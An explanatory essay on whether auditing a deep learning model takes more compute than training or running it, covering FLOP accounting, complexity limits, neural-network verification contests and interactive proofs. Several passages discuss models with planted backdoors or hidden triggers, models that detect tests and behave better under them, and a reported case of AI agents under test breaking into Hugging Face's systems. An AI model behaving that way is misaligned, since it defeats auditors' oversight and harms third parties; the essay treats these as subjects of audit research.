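# Does auditing a deep learning model take more compute than the model itself?

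## What is being compared: the audit, the model and their compute

A deep learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can read those numbers the way an engineer reads source code, so people who want to know what a model will do test it, examine its internals, or train other programs to inspect its output. An audit is any such procedure that ends in a justified claim about how the model behaves. The target model is the model being audited. The auditor is the person, program, other model, or mixture of these that does the checking.

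Audits and models both use computing power, and everyday intuitions conflict about whether an audit has to use more than the model does. The surest way to learn what a computation will output is to run it, which suggests that a checker needs at least as much computing power as the thing it checks. On the other hand, anybody can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even if it took an hour to fill in.

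If a sound audit takes k times the compute of training, auditing takes k/(1 + k) of the combined compute budget, which is half when k is 1 and three quarters when k is 3. With an audit that large, a developer either spends most of its compute on auditing or lets auditing fall behind, and an outside auditor with less hardware than the developer cannot do the audit at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims with access to non-public information, so that companies are not "checking their own homework". The EU's AI Act already makes some testing compulsory. It presumes that a model is among the most advanced once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the provider's resulting duties, which include evaluating the model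 and deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses.

### Compute, parameters and runs

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP per second, which looks almost the same on the page, measures the speed of a chip.)

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens in Meta's Llama 3 models average 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so 1,000 tokens fill a page or two. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it predicts the next token from the tokens so far. During training, the model makes these predictions across a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.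 A run is one use of the trained model on one input, from prompt to finished output.

What all this costs follows from a short count, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out for the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Nearly all the work in a transformer consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. Each weight therefore accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, and a model with N parameters spends about 2N FLOP on every token that it reads or writes. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the machine has to compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. That makes 2N + 4N =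 6N per training token, and for D training tokens:

- compute of training ≈ 6 × N × D
- compute of a run ≈ 2 × N × (tokens in the prompt and the output)

For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 3.8 × 10^25. The agreement may only show that Meta used the same formula. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) provides a better test because it counts the operations in each component of two Llama 2 models. Its totals are 12% and 13% higher than the formula's.

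The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. The compute this step takes per token grows with the length of the text. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it adds 2 × (number of layers) × (length of the text) × (width of the network) to the 2N. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, with 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the added term equals 2N only when the text is nearly 200,000 tokens long. It can be ignored for a short exchange, but not for a run that works through a whole code base.

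A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters in N for such models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, and generating the answers also takes compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, one for a reference copy of the model to process it, and the usual 6N to learn from it, for a total of 10N per generated token.

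In the annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts the same factor-6 formula for some large language models. It also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. It tolerates an error of 30%. The Commission also lets developers leave purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations, out of the training total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, favour a similar exemption for work that serves only to reduce risks to society, because counting it would give developers a reason to test less. A training total that uses these exemptions contains no auditing, so audit compute can be divided by it without counting any work twice.

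### Three ratios and a worked example

A model uses compute during training and each time someone runs it, so "more compute than the model" can mean several things. The run ratio divides the audit's compute by the compute of one run of the trained model. The training ratio divides it by the compute of training, and the deployment ratio divides it by the compute of all deployed use.

Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (Willison 2024). Training such a model takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. If an auditor tests the model on a million inputs, each a run of that length, the test runs take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. For the deployment ratio, we assume that users make 100 million such runs a day for a year.

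| Ratio | The audit's compute divided by that of | A million test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Run ratio | one run | 1,000,000 |
| Training ratio | the training run | about 0.002% |
| Deployment ratio | all deployed use | about 0.003% |

The same audit uses a million times as much compute as a single run of the model, but about 45,000 times less than training it. On chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second that achieve half of it (the figures in one of the European Commission's examples), training takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and the million test runs take 79. Generating text usually keeps chips less busy than training does, so the tests would take more than 79 chip-hours in practice, but still far fewer than training.

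When the audit consists only of test runs, the training ratio doesn't depend on the model's size. Testing takes 2N per token and training takes 6N, so the ratio is the number of audit tokens divided by three times the number of training tokens. For the model in the example, testing would take as much compute as training once the auditor had run it on 45 trillion tokens, which is 45 billion runs of 1,000 tokens each. If the runs were longer, fewer would be needed. A million long tasks of 100,000 tokens each would take about 0.2% of the training compute, before any allowance for attention.

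The run ratio matters to a company that wants to check every answer before a user sees it, because a check that takes as much compute as the run doubles the compute needed to serve each answer. The training ratio matters to someone deciding whether a model is fit to release. The deployment ratio suits a model that stays in service for a long time, since even an audit that takes a lot of compute may use little compared with the deployment it covers.

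An audit's compute should include any runs of the target model that are made for the audit. Auditors often use a probe, a small network trained to predict some property from the target model's outputs or internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers during a run). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) built probes of at most 30,000 parameters to detect lies in the answers of four language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. By the 2N rule, one pass through such a probe takes at most about 60,000 FLOP. But to get the activations, they first had to replay each transcript through the target model, which takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for Llama 3.3. When a probe is used to monitor a model in live use, those runs happen anyway and don't count toward the audit.

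### What an audit can claim

How much compute an audit needs also depends on what its author wants to be able to say at the end. Imagine a model that answers nurses' questions about drug doses. An auditor might try to establish any of these:

- **One output is acceptable.** This answer to this question gives a safe dose. Other questions do not come into it.
- **The average is acceptable.** Over the questions that nurses ask, at least 98% of answers are right. This is an average-case claim: it concerns an average over a stated distribution of inputs, and it lapses if nurses start to ask different things.
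- **Failures are rarer than a stated rate.** Fewer than one answer in ten million recommends a lethal dose. The claim again refers to a distribution of inputs, but the events it concerns may never turn up in a test of ordinary size.
- **No input causes failure.** Whatever anybody types, including someone who is trying to get a lethal dose out of the model, no lethal dose appears. This is a worst-case claim. The same term covers claims about every model of some class.

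All of them need a specification, an exact statement of what the system should or should not do. A pharmacist can write one for maximum doses, but writing one for "gives good advice" is much harder, and no amount of compute can replace a missing specification.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that no input makes a model fail, but confirming the claim by testing alone requires trying every input. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10^51 possible ten-token prompts. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on all of them would take on the order of 10^63 FLOP, while training it took less than 10^25. A worst-case claim about such a model therefore needs an argument based on how the model works, and how much compute such an argument takes is a separate question from how much test runs take.

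### What the model does while someone checks it

The target model's outputs can depend on the audit in different ways. "Attitude" here means only this dependence and implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

A helpful model supplies something that makes the check easier, such as a proof that a simple program can go through line by line. An indifferent model, such as a network that sorts X-ray images, behaves the same way whether or not anybody is checking. Ordinary statistical testing assumes indifference, because it treats behaviour under test as a sample of behaviour in use. That assumption fails for a model that is hiding something. Somebody may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on rare chosen inputs that an auditor is unlikely to guess. Or training may have produced a model that detects signs of a test and behaves better when it finds them.

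The company behind the model can also hide things, for instance by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much auditors must trust the company. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet achievable, for both technical and organisational reasons.

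The difficulty of an audit depends on both the claim it has to establish and whether the model was built to help or hinder it. Establishing an average over everyday inputs is a modest goal when the model was built to do neither. It is much harder to show that no input triggers a failure in a model that someone built to conceal one. Two people can therefore disagree about whether audits need more compute than models and both be right, if they have different combinations of claim and model in mind.

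### Access, labels and people

Compute is only one input to an audit. Goyal and colleagues also consider access (whether the auditor sees only the model's answers or also its internal activations) and data (how many queries the auditor may make), and they ask how far one of these three resources can substitute for another. They measure compute by the number of parameters in the probe, so their figures do not translate directly into FLOP.

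A FLOP count leaves out human labour. Casper and colleagues point out that training data produced by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-made data is cheap but uses a lot. The same trade-off applies to auditing. The million test runs in the example take 79 hours on a chip and produce a million answers, which a person or a model has to judge. At a minute each, reading them would take one person more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Using a second model of the same size as the judge reduces the human hours but roughly doubles the compute, and that model's reliability also has to be checked.

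Sometimes an audit is limited by restrictions that more compute would not lift. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

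## Limits from complexity theory on predicting a program or proving facts about a network

The strongest theoretical case that auditing takes more compute than the model does comes from proven limits on computation in general, which apply even to an auditor with full access to the model's weights. Under these limits, predicting a single output takes about as much compute as running the model once. Proving a claim about every possible input can take much more.

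### Predicting a single output

The broadest limit is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never recommending a lethal dose. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reproduces the standard proof, which relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. For any program X, we can build a larger program that runs X and then recommends a lethal dose. The larger program makes that recommendation exactly when X stops, so an algorithm that could always detect whether a program ever recommends a lethal dose would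 solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem depends on programs being able to run forever. A language model with fixed weights and a cap on the length of its prompts and answers always stops. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. Giving a model tools and a growing memory brings it closer to the theorem's assumptions, though no real memory is unlimited. The theorem also doesn't involve amounts of compute, because it rules out a perfect checker for all programs however much compute the checker has.

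A result about compute has to apply to programs with limited running time. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers given sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program can solve in less. The proof uses a diagonal argument, in which a program runs a checker that predicts its answer, then gives the opposite answer. Suppose that a checker needed only a thousand steps to predict the yes-or-no answer of any program that runs for up to a million steps.

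1. Write a program D whose input is the text of some program. D uses the checker to predict what that program will answer when it receives its own text as input.
2. D then gives the opposite answer.
3. D needs a thousand steps for the checker and a few more to reverse the answer, so it finishes well within a million steps. The checker should therefore be able to predict it.
4. Now give D its own text. If the checker predicts "yes", D answers "no", and if it predicts "no", D answers "yes".

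The checker is wrong about D either way, so no such checker exists. This holds however the checker works, as long as D can run it.

The contradiction disappears if the checker needs more than a million steps, because D then runs out of time before the checker finishes. A checker with that many steps can simply run the program and read off the answer. The formal theorem leaves a small gap between the two cases, because simulating a program takes somewhat longer than running it directly. So a run ratio of about one is both necessary and sufficient for a checker that has to work for every program.

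Even that bound is weaker than it looks for a trained network, because the argument produces only one program, which contains a copy of its own checker. Ordinary networks contain no such copy. Many long computations are also easy to predict, such as a program that counts to a million and then always answers "yes".

Stephen Wolfram calls the informal version of the idea computational irreducibility. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that many systems, including very simple ones, can't be predicted much faster than by running them step by step. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram knew of no shortcut to the colour of the middle cell after a billion steps, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether one exists. Rule 90 is just as simple but has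 a shortcut. Starting from one black cell, it produces Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black, and a formula gives the colour of any cell directly. Irreducibility therefore has to be established separately for each system, and how simple or complex the rules are is a poor guide to it.

Even if a language model were completely irreducible, an auditor could predict its answer to one prompt by running a second copy first. If the model picks its words partly at random, both copies must use the same random numbers. Running the second copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama for 1,000 tokens takes about 0.3 seconds on the chip in the earlier example.

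### Claims about every input

Trying every input is infeasible even for small networks. A network with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2^100 possible cases, or about 10^30. If the network had only 35,000 parameters, running it on all of them would still take more than two billion times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

Probably no method does vastly better than this on every network. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Here, a solution is an input that makes the network break a rule, and one run is enough to confirm it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every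 problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it, and the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

The proof works by translating logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find a setting of the variables that makes every clause true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 test networks that encode such formulas, with up to 100 variables each. These networks have one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. A network of that shape can work as follows, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false:

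- **Clauses.** For "A or not B or C", one unit computes ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c). The result is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- **Variables.** Inputs can be fractions, which have no meaning in the puzzle. For each input x, two units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms.

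The verifier must determine whether any input between 0 and 1 makes the first output at least 1 and the second output at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that could do this quickly for every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness describes how the compute needed for verification grows with size across an infinite family of networks, based on the hardest networks of each size. It doesn't establish how hard a particular network is to verify, or how many of the networks people train are among the hard ones. Measuring either requires experiments with real verifiers.

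### How verifiers avoid trying every case

Most of the leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU produces a number between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier can then branch by splitting the input range at 0. When x is 0 or more, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is x. When x is 0 or less, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

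A better bound makes the branching unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, and these two linear bounds add up to 1.

Verifiers apply the same steps to networks with thousands of ReLUs. They bound the output over a region of inputs and, if the bound is too loose, split the region or one of the ReLUs into two cases and bound each separately. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative over the region needs no split. If k ReLUs have inputs that can be positive or negative, there may be up to 2^k cases, so the compute can grow exponentially with k. A proof takes roughly the number of cases multiplied by the compute needed to bound one. Bounding with simple ranges takes about as much compute as two runs of the network, and tighter bounds take more. A claim that needs no splits can therefore take little compute to prove, while one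 that needs a billion splits takes as much as billions of runs.

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest between verifiers. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 verifiers on rented machines of equal cost, most with a single GPU. The main track contained 3,373 claims about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182 by finding counterexamples, leaving 6% undecided. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that never branches, found 1,007 counterexamples but proved only 544 claims, so it is evidently much easier for simple tools to find a failure than to prove that there is none.

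The results of α,β-CROWN on four sets of networks show how much the difficulty varies. The time limits are averages per claim.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generated camera images (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
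| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters does not by itself determine how hard a claim is to settle. The verifier settled nearly every claim about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but left a fifth of the claims about the CIFAR-100 classifiers undecided. The generator claims involve only five inputs. With few inputs and a small region, most ReLUs stay on one side of zero, so the verifier has few of them to split into cases. The CIFAR-100 set also excludes claims that a basic method could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

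Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on the aircraft networks in 2017. Verification took from seconds to days and left some claims unsettled. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 claims within two minutes each. The worst-case theorem had not changed, but the methods and hardware had. Measured by the run ratio, these proofs may still take a lot of compute. Even at a modest trillion FLOP per second, two minutes is enough for more than four billion runs of such a small network.

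Most of the image claims are also narrow, since proving one shows only that small changes to a single photograph's pixels cannot change the network's label. No verifier can check that a network labels every photograph of a cat correctly, because nobody can specify that claim formally.

Language models are far beyond what these tools can handle. The largest network in the 2026 contest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and the largest Llama 3 has about 3,000 times as many. Transformers are also harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. One set of claims in the contest concerns two transformers that classify images, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of test images correctly. Another set concerns chatbots, including whether a system recognises questions about whether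 it is human. The verifier examines only a sentence classifier of about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that turns the sentences into lists of numbers for it.

Verifiers contain bugs too. The contest's fourth-placed entry gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Finding a proof and checking it would then be separate steps, and checking would take much less compute.

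### Training a network to be easier to verify

Developers can also reduce the compute needed for a proof by changing the network. During training, a program can bound the network's outputs over a neighbourhood of each training image and adjust the weights so that even the worst value within the bounds gives the right label. The resulting network tends to have bounds tight enough for a verifier to use. This moves part of the audit's compute into training.

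Training a network this way also lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. One network, trained to withstand changes to every pixel of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% of the images would keep their correct label under such changes, and ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider version of the same network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier proved only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. When Kaulen trained the original design for changes four times as large, timeouts fell to 1.3%, but the network labelled only 57.2% of the images correctly.

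Across all six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or about 5%. If each timeout used the full 1,000 seconds, these failures alone took nearly 35 days of machine time. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck even for networks trained to be verifiable.

A network can also be made harder to verify without changing its outputs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed a program to the contest that does this by increasing the number of ReLUs that can be either active or inactive. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore require very different amounts of compute to audit, which a developer could exploit to frustrate an auditor.

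### Two claims of a general barrier

Some authors draw much stronger conclusions from complexity theory. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying the safety of highly capable AI is computationally intractable, and starts from four premises:

- Capable systems can represent any true-or-false function on a given set of inputs.
- A system is safe only if no input at all leads to catastrophe.
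- A higher error rate never means a lower risk.
- The error rate that society tolerates shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful.

The central proof resembles the one for ReLU networks. Yao turns a logical formula with m variables into a system that takes a setting of the variables as input and acts safely whenever that setting makes the formula true. If any setting makes the formula false, the system fails on at least 1/2^m of its inputs. A checker that could detect such a small error rate could therefore decide whether the formula is always true, which is as hard as proving that a 3-SAT instance has no solution.

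The premise about expressiveness concerns everything an architecture could represent, but an auditor has one trained model, and the premise doesn't imply that training produces one of the hard cases. Yao also makes a small error in using the premise, which is defined for m inputs, while the proof needs it to cover all 2^m settings of m variables. The error is easy to fix because ReLU networks can encode any formula directly.

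Yao gives a better defence of the worst-case premise, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals may search for the edge cases that random tests miss, and that a single failure may be irreversible. These are good reasons to want a claim about every input to a model. But the hardness proof also takes the worst case over all models in a class. Applying it to a particular model requires a reason to think that someone, or the training process, made that model especially hard to check.

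The premise that tolerance for error will shrink is plausible, but the proof does not cover the error rate Yao expects society to demand. Yao puts that rate at one in a billion or lower, and claims that for sufficiently complex systems this target lies in the intractable region. The proof covers only thresholds below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits. With 30 or more input bits, these thresholds are all below one in a billion, so the theorem does not apply to Yao's one-in-a-billion target. With 29 or fewer, there are at most 537 million inputs, and the auditor can try every one. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama and runs of 1,000 tokens, trying 537 million inputs would take about 1% of the training compute.

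Yao also describes a system with a hidden trigger that depends on a cryptographic function, which looks random to anyone without the key. Yao claims that verifying this system takes exponential effort, but the trigger goes off on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about one time in a million. A trigger that went off on one input in 2^100 would be a real problem for an auditor, and a corrected proof might establish how hard it is to find. Another of Yao's results, that robustly safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, contradicts its own proof. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. A network with some margin to spare would then stay safe under any small enough change, so the safe networks around it would occupy more than zero volume.

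Gumbau Mezquita considers systems that can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory, and that can rewrite themselves in any computable way. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for all such systems. He answers the objection that real machines are finite with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. An auditor, however, has one model on known hardware, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can settle a claim about any one fixed finite system. He adds that the search may take hopelessly long, as in chess, which has roughly 10^44 positions. This limit applies to exhaustive search, which branch and bound is designed to avoid.

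He also argues that any checker that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so a system can behave well in that part and badly elsewhere. This is true if the auditor only runs the model on a fixed list of inputs, and is a good reason to keep test questions secret. But an auditor who can read the weights isn't limited in this way. For example, the two-line proof about ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) covers infinitely many inputs and takes only a handful of operations.

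Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding a second AI as supervisor does not help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it watches, and would then need a supervisor of its own. But "general" here means able to carry out any computation, a standard that almost every programming language meets. Being general in this sense doesn't determine how much compute the supervisor uses. His theorem also assumes that the supervisor rewrites itself, which a frozen checking program does not do.

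Self-modification is the part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument that is hardest to dismiss. He proves that, for certain ways of rewriting programs, no algorithm can tell in advance, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its safety. He accepts that whether any particular deployed system ever goes wrong in this way is an empirical question. He also allows that an auditor can still check each new version before anyone uses it, but the system must then halt after every change. If auditors can't reuse earlier work, a model that changes every week needs 52 audits a year, while a frozen model needs only one.

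## Checking a stronger machine's work when it supplies a proof

The hardness results for worst-case claims assume that the auditor works alone. Help from someone who already knows the answer can greatly reduce the auditor's work. For example, if someone else supplies a counterexample, the auditor only has to confirm it. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak machine can also check claims it could never settle by itself, even the claim that no counterexample exists, if a stronger machine supplies a proof.

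The stronger machine is the prover and the weaker one is the verifier. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, because a good protocol exposes false claims no matter what messages the prover sends.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

In the 1970s, Rusins Freivalds found a way to check a matrix multiplication with far less work than doing it. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in a transformer. Suppose a prover multiplies two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the product C. The ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. The verifier picks a column r of n random numbers, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and checks whether this equals C times r. The check takes only 3n² multiplications, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ for nearly every r. When n is 16,384, the width of the largest Llama 3 model, the check takes about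 5,500 times fewer multiplications than the ordinary method.

In a run of 1,000 tokens, the model multiplies each weight matrix by 1,000 columns of activations. For a square weight matrix of that width, the check takes about 1/900 of those multiplications, as long as the prover supplies the intermediate results. The verifier can therefore do far less work than one run takes, which is impossible for a checker that works alone and has to handle every program. Chips round their results, so two honest parties can get slightly different answers. The verifier must either tolerate small differences or require arithmetic that both sides can reproduce exactly.

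### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, the verifier sends the prover random challenges and accepts or rejects the claim after a series of replies. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but even the most powerful prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Repeating the proof can make that chance arbitrarily small.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex is in PSPACE, and every known method takes exponential time as the board grows. Shamir's theorem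 implies that a prover with enough compute could convince someone with an ordinary laptop of the answer.

The main tool in the proof is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs while evaluating the polynomial only once. In an example with g(x, y) = 3x²y + 2x + y, the prover claims that the four values of g where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 9. Both sides calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, though the numbers here are too small for this to matter.

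1. The prover adds up g over y alone and sends the result, s₁(x) = 3x² + 4x + 1. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 3, and computes s₁(3) = 40. The prover replies with s₂(y) = g(3, y) = 28y + 6. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 6 + 34 = 40.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 2, and computes s₂(2) = 62. It then evaluates g(3, 2) itself, gets 62, and accepts.

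Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. The true s₁ would reveal the error, so the prover sends a different quadratic, such as 3x² + 5x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so they almost certainly differ at a random point. At the random number 3, the false quadratic gives 43 and the true one gives 40. The prover must now send a linear polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 43, such as 29y + 7. At y = 2 this gives 65, but the verifier's own evaluation of g gives 62, so it rejects the claim. A false claim passes with probability at most 3/101, and a larger modulus makes that probability negligible.

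Adding up the four values directly takes four evaluations of g. The verifier makes one, plus some small sums, and the prover makes up to nine. With 30 variables and no exponent above 2, direct addition takes about a billion evaluations and the prover makes about three billion. The verifier still makes one, and also checks 30 quadratics.

Logic puzzles can be rewritten as sums of this kind. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "A or not B or C" becomes 1 − (1 − a)b(1 − c), which is 0 only when the clause is false. Multiplying the polynomials for all the clauses gives a polynomial that equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other assignment, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. A prover can show that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution by proving that this sum is 0, using a modulus larger than any possible count so that a nonzero count can't wrap round to 0.

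A puzzle without a solution corresponds to a ReLU network that never breaks its rule, so sum-check can also prove a worst-case claim about one of these hard networks. For a puzzle with 100 variables, the verifier takes part in 100 short rounds. The prover still has to do the exponential work, which may mean around 2^100 evaluations, more than any computer can do.

### Provers that have to run on real computers

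In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed an interactive proof for customers who pay someone else to run a computation. It treats the computation as a stack of layers, each calculated from the one below. The prover states the output, and sum-check reduces that claim to a claim about the layer below. This repeats down the stack until the claim is only about the input, which the verifier can check directly. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the layers' width. Researchers call such a proof doubly efficient because, at least in principle, both the prover and the verifier are practical to run.

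Neural networks suit this method because they are wide and have few layers. Each token in generated text depends on all the earlier ones, but the prover can hand over the finished text, which lets the verifier treat all the predictions as one pass through the network. The weights count as part of the input, so the verifier normally has to read them. Reading N weights once takes about N operations, while a 1,000-token run takes 2,000N, so in theory the verifier could need roughly a thousandth of the run's compute. If the developer has published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, the verifier may not need to read them at all.

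To check a trained model's accuracy, the verifier has to know about the data as well as the computation. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied this problem in 2021 as PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. The prover offers a model and claims it is nearly as accurate as the best model in some class. The verifier should accept if this is true and reject if the model is clearly worse, using fewer labelled examples than it would need to train a model itself.

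They found the saving depends heavily on the class. For one class, training takes about d examples, where d measures how flexible the class is, and verification takes only about √d. For another, learning seems to require choosing inputs and asking for their labels, but random examples are enough for the verifier. The verifier includes inputs whose labels it already knows among its questions to the prover, so a prover that invents labels risks contradicting a known one. For a third class, verification takes almost as many examples as learning. Saachi Mutreja and Shafer later proved that a verifier with random examples always needs at least about √d of them. If learning takes a million examples, verification takes at least about a thousand. These results concern data rather than FLOP, and the guarantee is only average-case.

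Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed in 2024 to train models that prove each of their own answers. Their test case was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the model might answer 53 and add that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide the left side of the equation, so none can be larger than 53. No model can prove a wrong answer, though it may fail to prove some correct ones. A valid proof therefore guarantees that the particular answer a user receives is correct, which an average accuracy score cannot do. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that this works only for problems that already have an interactive proof.

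### When part of the check is a human judgement

Few of the questions people most want to ask about an AI system have a formula. In the sum-check example, the claim concerned only zeros and ones, but the verifier finishes by evaluating g at (3, 2), which it can do because g is a polynomial. If a step of the computation were "Would a lawyer accept this clause?", a lawyer could answer for a real clause but not for a point that doesn't correspond to any clause.

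Complexity theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) objects that IP = PSPACE no longer holds when a computation relies on human judgement of this kind. He is right about the theorem, so it can't be applied directly to a claim such as "this contract contains nothing the client would regret". His objection doesn't affect proofs that a particular network produced a particular output, because every step of that computation is exactly defined.

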